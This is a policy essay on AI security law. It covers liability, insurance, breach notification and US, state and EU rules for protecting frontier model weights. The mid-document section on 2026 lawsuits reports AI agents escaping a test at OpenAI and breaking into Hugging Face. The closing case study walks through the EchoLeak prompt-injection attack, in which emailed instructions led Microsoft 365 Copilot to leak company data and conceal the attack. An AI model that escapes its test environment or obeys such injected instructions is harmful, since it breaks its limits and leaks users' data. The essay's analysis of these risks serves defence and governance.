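The current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, seems unlikely to act before anyone is harmed. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, partly because unfairness requires proof of real injury. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025. In September 2026 Ferguson took a firmer position on AI agents, saying that under existing law companies are responsible for what their agents do.

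### The lawsuits of 2026

No American court seems to have decided whether the maker of an attacked AI system must compensate the people harmed. The prominent cases of 2026 instead concern attacks by AI agents. In July, agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

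California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a suit under the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, so the injunction matters much more. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI companies under the same law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

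These cases could still affect liability for attacked systems. A hijacked agent can harm outsiders, as an escaped one can, and a court that held OpenAI responsible for its agents might not excuse a developer whose agent had followed an attacker's instructions. But that developer could blame a criminal, which OpenAI cannot do. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

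### Safe harbours

Ohio's safe harbour protects a business sued in tort over a breach of personal information if the business proves that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. How much the business must do depends on its size and how sensitive its data is. Connecticut passed a version in 2021 that protects businesses only from punitive damages.

Safe harbour laws appeal to small firms because they provide a list of steps to follow and legal protection for completing it, whereas negligence law requires reasonable care without specifying what that involves.

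Critics object that safe harbours freeze the standard of care. Courts can normally find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs were liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. A safe harbour protects a firm from such a finding if it has followed the framework. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a framework changes, but this keeps the standard current only if the publisher revises the framework promptly.

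The objection is especially strong for AI. Suppose a hijacked assistant leaks a shop's customer records. The shop might qualify for Ohio's legal defence because of its passwords and firewalls, even if it had done nothing about prompt injection. The customers could reply that ignoring a well-known risk is not reasonable conformity, since under most frameworks firms are supposed to assess their own risks. Connecticut's approach looks safer while AI defences are changing so fast, because victims can still recover their actual losses.

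### What insurers reward and exclude

Firms that fear lawsuits buy insurance, so the effect of liability depends partly on what insurers reward. Schwarcz and Wolff's findings on cyberattack cover are discouraging, because insurers learn so little from the questionnaires firms fill in. For example, a firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if some of its old accounts lack it.

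Other evidence is more encouraging. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits the insurance market with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Weil and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which healthcare organisations that had adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework saw smaller premium increases. Insurers may be able to promote a few simple precautions even if they cannot judge a whole system. For AI, an insurer could ask whether an agent needs approval before it sends money, but would struggle to find out how well the model resists hidden instructions.

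Many insurers would rather avoid the risk. In 2024 they worried about "silent AI", meaning cover that older policies provide by accident because they do not mention AI. Weil and colleagues cite a law firm that had not yet seen AI exclusions in traditional policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. Start-ups have begun to sell dedicated AI policies, according to an Institute for Law & AI blog post whose author works for one such start-up.

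An insurance exclusion can improve a well-funded firm's incentives, because the firm again has to pay for its own mistakes. A firm with few assets would have little to lose with or without the exclusion, and its victims might have nobody to collect from.

### Telling people about breaches

Breach notification laws are one type of American security law with a measured benefit. California passed the first in 2002, and every state has since adopted one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times, using identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%.

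Vaaler later found that the laws had almost no effect on the number of breaches. This is consistent with the 6% benefit, because a person who learns of a leak can freeze their credit or watch their bank account, which reduces the harm even if firms are no more careful. The true benefit may be larger than 6%, because notices may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would raise the number of reports in states with a law.

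The notification laws already apply if a hijacked assistant leaks the kinds of personal data they cover, but not if it leaks a confidential bid or an attacker plants a false fact in its memory. A duty to tell customers about those attacks would let them check recent payments and delete the false fact before the assistant used it. More victims would also learn that they had someone to sue, which is one reason firms would resist the duty.

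## Securing frontier AI developers: RAND's four options and the first laws

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, usually keep their models' weights secret. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. People harmed as a result might have no connection with the developer and no way to trace the harm to the theft, so lawsuits would help them little. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways for the US government and the industry to prevent such thefts. California, New York and the EU already have rules on the subject, but the two state laws let each developer decide how well to protect its weights.

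### What RAND studied

The RAND team compared American schemes that make private firms follow security rules. It says it studied seven but lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, other defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. The team also reviewed earlier research and, in early 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few worked for an AI developer at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

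Mitch and colleagues conclude that a scheme needs an overseer with enough legal power, staff and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to check that firms meet them, and penalties or rewards large enough to matter to firms. When any of these is weak, fewer firms comply.

Nuclear power has all four. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor. It must report events that could compromise security, and the commission concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. The commission publishes its enforcement actions and can revoke a licence, so a company could lose its whole business by neglecting security.

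The scheme for health records, under a law called HIPAA, is much weaker. It covers more than a million organisations, and for years the health department mostly let them assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose, and at one point there were only 60. If each had inspected one organisation a week, covering them all would have taken more than 300 years.

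Frontier developers would be easier to oversee because there are so few of them, but even rules that cover few companies can become outdated or lapse. The rules for chemical plants applied only to high-risk sites, yet officials did not revise the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the government lost its power to enforce the rules when the law behind them expired in 2023.

### The four options

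Under the strictest option, government-enforced standards, Congress would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce. Its rules would depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to keep out even the spies of hostile states. It would also have to report serious break-ins within 72 hours, admit inspectors and let government specialists attack its systems. The regulator could halt training and impose fines. For the worst failures, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

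The example tiers need more work. The lowest tier has no minimum model size. Taken literally, it would require a student to register a small language model trained for a class project.

Under a narrower scheme, only developers whose models federal agencies use would need authorisation. Approved auditors would check their security, with stricter rules for models that handle more sensitive data. Agencies can already use several leading models through approved cloud services, but developers do not have to apply all the same controls to the computers on which they build the models, so a saboteur could tamper with a model before it reaches the cloud. The scheme would close this gap, but it would need qualified auditors, and a shortage of them helped to halt CMMC.

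Developers could instead form a consortium that certified its members. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept audits and publish their certification status. The electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some firms did not fully comply. The industry therefore asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005. Mitch and colleagues say that the payment card rules also depend on powers authorised by government. That seems doubtful, because banks and card networks enforce those rules mostly through contracts. Either way, AI developers have no equivalent of a card network that could cut off a careless member's income.

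The lightest option is self-regulation with government help. Agencies would share intelligence about likely attackers, develop technical standards, test developers' defences and help to vet staff. Government tests can last longer than commercial ones, which typically take two or three months. One government team spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, but the agency that ran the exercise lost some of its testers in 2025.

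Vetting is meant to stop insider threats. A developer could submit the names of applicants for sensitive jobs, and the government would check them for links to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. This check would miss an employee with a clean record who later took a bribe. Full security clearances would include continuous checks, but only US citizens can get them, and AI research relies heavily on people born abroad.

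Standards would help with less familiar precautions. The RAND team compared 126 measures for protecting weights with existing standards and found that several had no detailed standard. One of these is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the hardware limited the rate to 10 megabytes a second, the theft would take more than two days, which gives the developer time to detect it. Customers who receive only text would hardly notice the limit, because text takes up little space.

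Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows. They score how well each option minimises the burden on industry, so the last column reverses their wording.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
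| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the team's judgements. The team says it could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security, because firms and regulators publish so little data on how secure the firms are. The ratings also depend partly on how the team designed the options. Government standards score "high" because the team assumes the regulator has expert staff and good technical standards, but the health record rules had legal force too. The burden of industry certification is also uncertain, since the team calls it moderate in its more detailed comparison.

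RAND's four options do not include liability. The omission is defensible because the theft of model weights fits Shavell's case for regulation well. Victims would struggle to trace the harm to its source, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay.

Required precautions also suit weight theft better than prompt injection, because ordinary security measures work against theft. A regulator can test a developer's defenses directly by hiring people to try to steal the weights. The test works best alongside inspections, because a developer that passes may still be vulnerable to a more skilled attacker.

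### Publishing a plan and following it

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders.

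The law goes beyond disclosure by requiring the developer to follow its own framework, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A more careful promise therefore carries greater legal risk. Suppose one developer promises that nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, and another promises only "suitable access controls". If both let an employee copy the weights without approval, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second may not have.

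A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may black out details that would help attackers, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to tell a strong plan from a weak one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

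The same amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, or if the harm amounts to a catastrophe. If an employee sold a copy to a foreign government that used it quietly for years, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Reports would be most useful before anyone is hurt, when officials could still warn other developers about the method.

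New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. On the security of weights, the final text is hardly more specific than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers the same developers and practices, but it requires the framework to describe those practices "in detail".

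New York's law is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. But New York defines an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline would not apply to a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

The large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and they share the cost of the state office that runs the scheme. This funding could spare the office the staff shortages that weakened the health record rules. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, but the law doesn't clearly let it set a minimum level of security.

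Neither state's law removes a developer's duties under other laws. A person harmed by a stolen model could still sue the developer for negligence and might use its broken promises as evidence, but would have to prove that the theft caused the harm.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

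### The European duty and its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is about as vague as the "appropriate" security in Article 15, but a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, spells out the requirement in more detail.

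A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a government, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer must take measures that meet the goal, but it can replace a measure listed in the code with another that achieves the same objective.

The code is more demanding than a requirement to publish a plan, because a developer cannot choose to ignore insiders. It is less definite than RAND's strictest option, which specifies that the top tier must withstand attacks by foreign states. A developer of the best models should expect such attacks, but the code leaves that judgement to the developer, at least until the Commission questions it.

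The code partly builds on promises developers had already made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies committed them to protect weights more strongly as models became more dangerous. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed the code. A developer that does not sign must still meet the duty in the act, but has to show in another way that its security is adequate.

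| Rule | What it requires for weights | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Adequate security; signatories set a goal that covers insiders and non-state outsiders | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

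For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. A $1 million fine would probably matter to such a company mainly because of the bad publicity.

### A possible federal law

A federal law could replace much of what the states have done. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Congress does not seem to have passed it.

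Audits could protect model weights better than published plans if auditors tested the developer's security directly. If they checked only whether the developer had followed its own plan, a developer with a weak plan could still pass.

The draft would also help with RAND's lightest option. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through fiscal 2035. The act gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to clarify that this protection covers AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI.

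### Cost and competition

The main objection to strict rules is that they would slow developers down. Staff would wait for permission to use the weights, and engineers would spend time on security instead of improving models. Foreign rivals, including Chinese companies, might not face the same rules. Small firms would struggle most with the cost, although the $500 million threshold exempts them from the main duties in California and New York. Developers also have their own reasons to protect such valuable weights, and the largest have the money and skill to do it.

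But a developer's own losses are only part of the harm. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the damage. A rule that applies to every developer also removes the disadvantage of paying for security when competitors don't, at least within one country.

Theft can also eliminate a developer's lead over foreign rivals, which is the concern behind the objection. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead, better security would delay it by one month, and a theft would wipe out its lead. With a 30% chance of theft, its expected lead is 8.4 months. If the security halves that chance, the expected lead rises to about 9.4 months, even after the delay. The security would increase the expected lead as long as it cut the chance of theft below about 24%.

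The example probably overstates the damage from a single theft, because the developer would keep improving its models and the thief would have to steal again to keep up. Securing the weights also doesn't stop a rival from learning a lot by querying a model that is for sale. Some precautions would delay a developer by much more than a month. Barring foreign researchers from sensitive work could slow a developer for years, so to be worthwhile it would have to prevent far more theft than a limit on how fast data can leave the building.

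## One attack under every regime: the 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw

In January 2025, researchers at a start-up called Aim Security found that a stranger could email an employee of any company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot and steal the company's confidential data. Copilot is the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, allowed the first known "zero-click" attack on a widely used AI assistant, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything.

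### The flaw and the fix

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. If the employee later asked about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then make the employee's software send sensitive information to the attacker.

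Microsoft had tried to prevent this by filtering for hidden instructions, removing outside links from Copilot's answers, and limiting the websites from which an answer could load content. Aim got past all three safeguards. Ravia (2025) describes them as best practice in Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and says that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting could have protected a customer.

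Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought this was very slow and blamed it partly on the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

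The flaw became public on 11 June 2025. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NIST's vulnerability database. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the attack as spreading beyond the component containing the flaw.

The attack does not seem to have harmed anyone. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, Aim knew of none, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. But Aim and CISA could easily have missed a real attack, because an attacker could include instructions in the email telling Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft was best placed to look for past attacks and also had the most to lose from finding one.

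Similar flaws have kept appearing in the same product. The Next Web describes one from June 2026 that needed a single click. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each got the data out in a different way and that Microsoft fixed all three within 16 weeks of learning about them. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made". Their employer, Cato Networks, bought Aim in 2025 and sells AI security products, so they have a reason to sound alarmed, but their attacks did work.

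### Each tool applied to EchoLeak

The answers below assume that each rule applied in full when Microsoft released Copilot, though few did. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The British code of practice came out in the same month that Aim found the flaw, and most of the other AI rules came later.

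| Tool | Does it cover Copilot? | Does it act before release? | What would it have required? | Would that have stopped the attack? | Who could have claimed or penalised? | Who would have learned of the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comiter's compliance programme | For government customers; otherwise probably optional | Yes | Suitability test, monitoring, response plan | Probably not | A regulator | The regulator, if it asked |
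| Pentagon certification and section 1513 | Only as AI supplied to the Pentagon | Yes, before a contract | 110 security requirements; the AI rules do not exist yet | Not the 110 requirements | The government, for false assurances | The Pentagon, if someone reported an incident |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Usually not | Yes | "Appropriate" security | Unclear | Market surveillance authorities | An authority that investigated |
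| ETSI standard and British code | Yes, but voluntary | Yes | Threat assessment, testing, minimum permissions | Possibly | Nobody, without a contract | Customers, through a general warning |
| British ban on default passwords | No | Yes | Nothing relevant | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Possible approval rule for agents | Probably | Yes | The user's approval before private data goes to a new address | Yes, if it covered every way out | A regulator | An inspector who tested for it |
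| EU product liability | Yes, but not a company's leaked files | No | Payment for the harm it covers | Unlikely | Nobody, for a company's leaked files | Nobody, without a lawsuit |
| US negligence law | Yes, but rarely purely financial loss | No | Reasonable care | Unclear | Customers, mainly under their contracts | The parties to a lawsuit |
| FTC enforcement | Yes, if consumers suffer substantial injury | Not usually | Reasonable security | Unclear | The FTC | The FTC, if it investigated |
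| Frontier developer laws | No, because the attack takes files, not weights | Yes | Nothing relevant | No | Nobody | Nobody |

The ETSI standard and the British code are the only existing AI rules that clearly cover Copilot. Lawmakers have mostly chosen which AI to regulate by what people use it for, who buys it or how much computation went into training it, but EchoLeak was dangerous because of what Copilot could read and where its answers could send data. An office assistant can have access to all of a company's secrets and still fall outside rules written for uses such as deciding who gets a loan.

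The standard could still have missed the flaw. It limits an AI system to the permissions it needs, but Copilot already lacked permission to send emails on its own. The data left through a Microsoft service that the safeguards trusted. An approval rule would fail in the same way if it treated every trusted service as safe. It would also be harder to check than it appears, because an inspector would have to think of every route data could take out of the system to test it. Researchers found three more such routes in 2026.

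Comiter's response plan would not have prevented the flaw, but it might have shortened the five months, since a company with a plan should know in advance which teams to call.

Rules that bind only the customer would have done very little. A defence contractor could have met all 110 requirements and still been exposed, because none of them changes how Copilot treats an email. Microsoft's repair protected every customer at once. This is a good reason to put the main duties on the developer when many firms use its assistant.

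The public learned about EchoLeak because Aim went looking for such a flaw and Microsoft agreed to publish it. TechBriefly (2025) quotes Microsoft as explaining that cloud companies used to keep flaws in their services quiet unless customers had to act. Microsoft promised more openness in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) and now publishes critical flaws in its cloud services. That policy is voluntary, and none of the rules in the table clearly requires a developer to publish a flaw that it fixed before anyone exploited it. Breach notification laws apply only when personal data has leaked.

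### Whether Microsoft's security was reasonable

Most of these tools depend on some idea of reasonable security. Comiter's programme requires "reasonable efforts", the AI Act requires "appropriate" security, and negligence law requires reasonable care. Even the password ban refers to "good industry practice". Product liability depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, but a court would hear much of the same evidence.

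Microsoft would have a respectable defence. It had several safeguards, and Aim's researchers needed about three months to work out how Copilot operated. Nobody had publicly shown a zero-click attack on such a product before.

But Microsoft had plenty of warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024. An email could make Copilot gather information from the user's inbox and put it into a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

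Reddy and Gujral think the design itself was at fault. They argue that the attack would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They also matched each step of EchoLeak to controls in NIST's catalogue, such as minimum permissions and limits on where information can flow. The match is much easier to see after the attack than before it. Microsoft had a safeguard against most of the steps, so an auditor using the catalogue might well have found that Copilot complied. The study relies on public documents, and Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack or test their proposed defences.

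Microsoft's filters were probably reasonable for early 2025. Its decision to let Copilot mix strangers' emails with internal files is harder to defend after the 2024 warning, and even harder by the time of the 2026 attacks.

Separating the two has a cost, however. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each spends an extra two minutes a week searching for outside emails by hand. At €40 an hour, this costs about €69,000 a year. If a leak would cost the company €2 million, the separation pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of a leak by about 3.5 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for a law firm that handles mergers but not for most businesses. It may be best to let customers choose, and Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft's patches reportedly added such an option.

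### Timing, checking and payment

Rules that apply before release could have required Microsoft to test for this kind of attack. Liability could have influenced the company only through fear of a future lawsuit, and because there was no known leak, nobody had a loss to sue over.

Courts can adapt more quickly, though. A court judging a leak in December 2026 could consider an attack that researchers published the same month. By contrast, ETSI and the British government took 19 months to turn a draft code into a European standard. About 18 months separated EchoLeak from the three later zero-click attacks. In that time, Copilot's new abilities gave attackers new ways to get data out, so a mandate precise enough to enforce would have needed at least one revision.

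The tools also differ in who checks compliance. Under the ETSI standard a developer can check itself, while the Pentagon planned to use private auditors. Neither would necessarily spend three months attacking one product, as Aim did. A two-week audit of Microsoft's paperwork would almost certainly have missed EchoLeak. A regulator could get better results by hiring teams like Aim's, but there would not be enough such teams to examine every assistant on the market.

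If the attack had succeeded, the customer would have borne most of the loss. A regulator's fine normally goes to the government, so to recover that loss the customer would have needed a contract claim or a liability rule that covered leaked business data.

### Changing one fact at a time

Liability looks weak here mainly because the likely loss was financial. If Copilot also controlled home heating, and a hidden instruction switched it off on a freezing night and left an elderly man with hypothermia, EU product liability would go from nearly useless to probably his best remedy. In the United States, he would still have to prove carelessness. The case for rules that apply before release would also be stronger, because money can't undo a serious injury.

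If the loss were again financial but the developer were a start-up with almost no assets, even a customer with a generous contract would recover very little. Compliance rules and mandates would then matter more, but they should preferably be few and cheap, because the start-up could not afford a long audit. A large customer could help by requiring the ETSI standard in its contract. Researchers would also be less likely to find the flaw. Aim studied one of the world's most widely used assistants, and researchers have much less reason to spend three months on a product with 50 customers.

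A reliable fix would change the ranking most. Gruss told Goldman that the long-term answer is to redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, either inside the model or in the software around it. If somebody found a cheap way to do this, a technical mandate would probably become the best tool, as it was for default passwords.

Negligence law would also work better, even without new legislation, because a victim could name the precaution the developer left out and show that it would have prevented the attack. But if the fix made assistants much less useful, a uniform mandate would be harder to justify, for the same reason that a general ban on using outside emails is hard to justify.

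### How the tools affect one another

A published standard can help either side in court. A customer suing over a leak like EchoLeak could cite the ETSI provisions on threat assessment and testing. Microsoft could reply that it had identified the threat and installed several safeguards. The standard's loose wording would favour Microsoft. If the standard specified the tests, the customer could compare them with Microsoft's records.

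Audits could also give insurers better information than their questionnaires do. But auditing policyholders would not have helped with EchoLeak, because they could not have prevented it. If an insurer covered 2,000 firms that used Copilot, and attackers stole data worth €500,000 from each of 100 firms (5%), the insurer would owe €50 million at once. The insurer would learn more from one thorough test of Copilot than from 2,000 questionnaires. Microsoft might refuse to share the results, since a claimant could use them to show that the company knew about a weakness.

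The same fear could make developers publish fewer flaws. A legal duty to publish serious flaws once they are fixed would remove that choice, and developers would accept the duty more readily under a rule that publication alone does not prove carelessness.

Safe harbours can remove the reason to do more than a standard requires. Suppose a developer already meets the standard and could spend €60,000 a year on a further defence that would prevent €200,000 of expected harm a year. If the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for any harm, the defence saves it an expected €100,000 a year, so it buys the defence. Under a safe harbour that blocks all claims, the defence saves it nothing.

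A safe harbour is more useful when firms are doing almost nothing, because legal protection may persuade them to adopt the standard. Legislators could keep much of that benefit by copying Connecticut, which removes only punitive damages. They could also withdraw the protection from any developer that leaves a reported flaw unfixed for more than, say, 90 days. Microsoft would have missed that deadline with EchoLeak but met it with at least one of the flaws reported in 2026.
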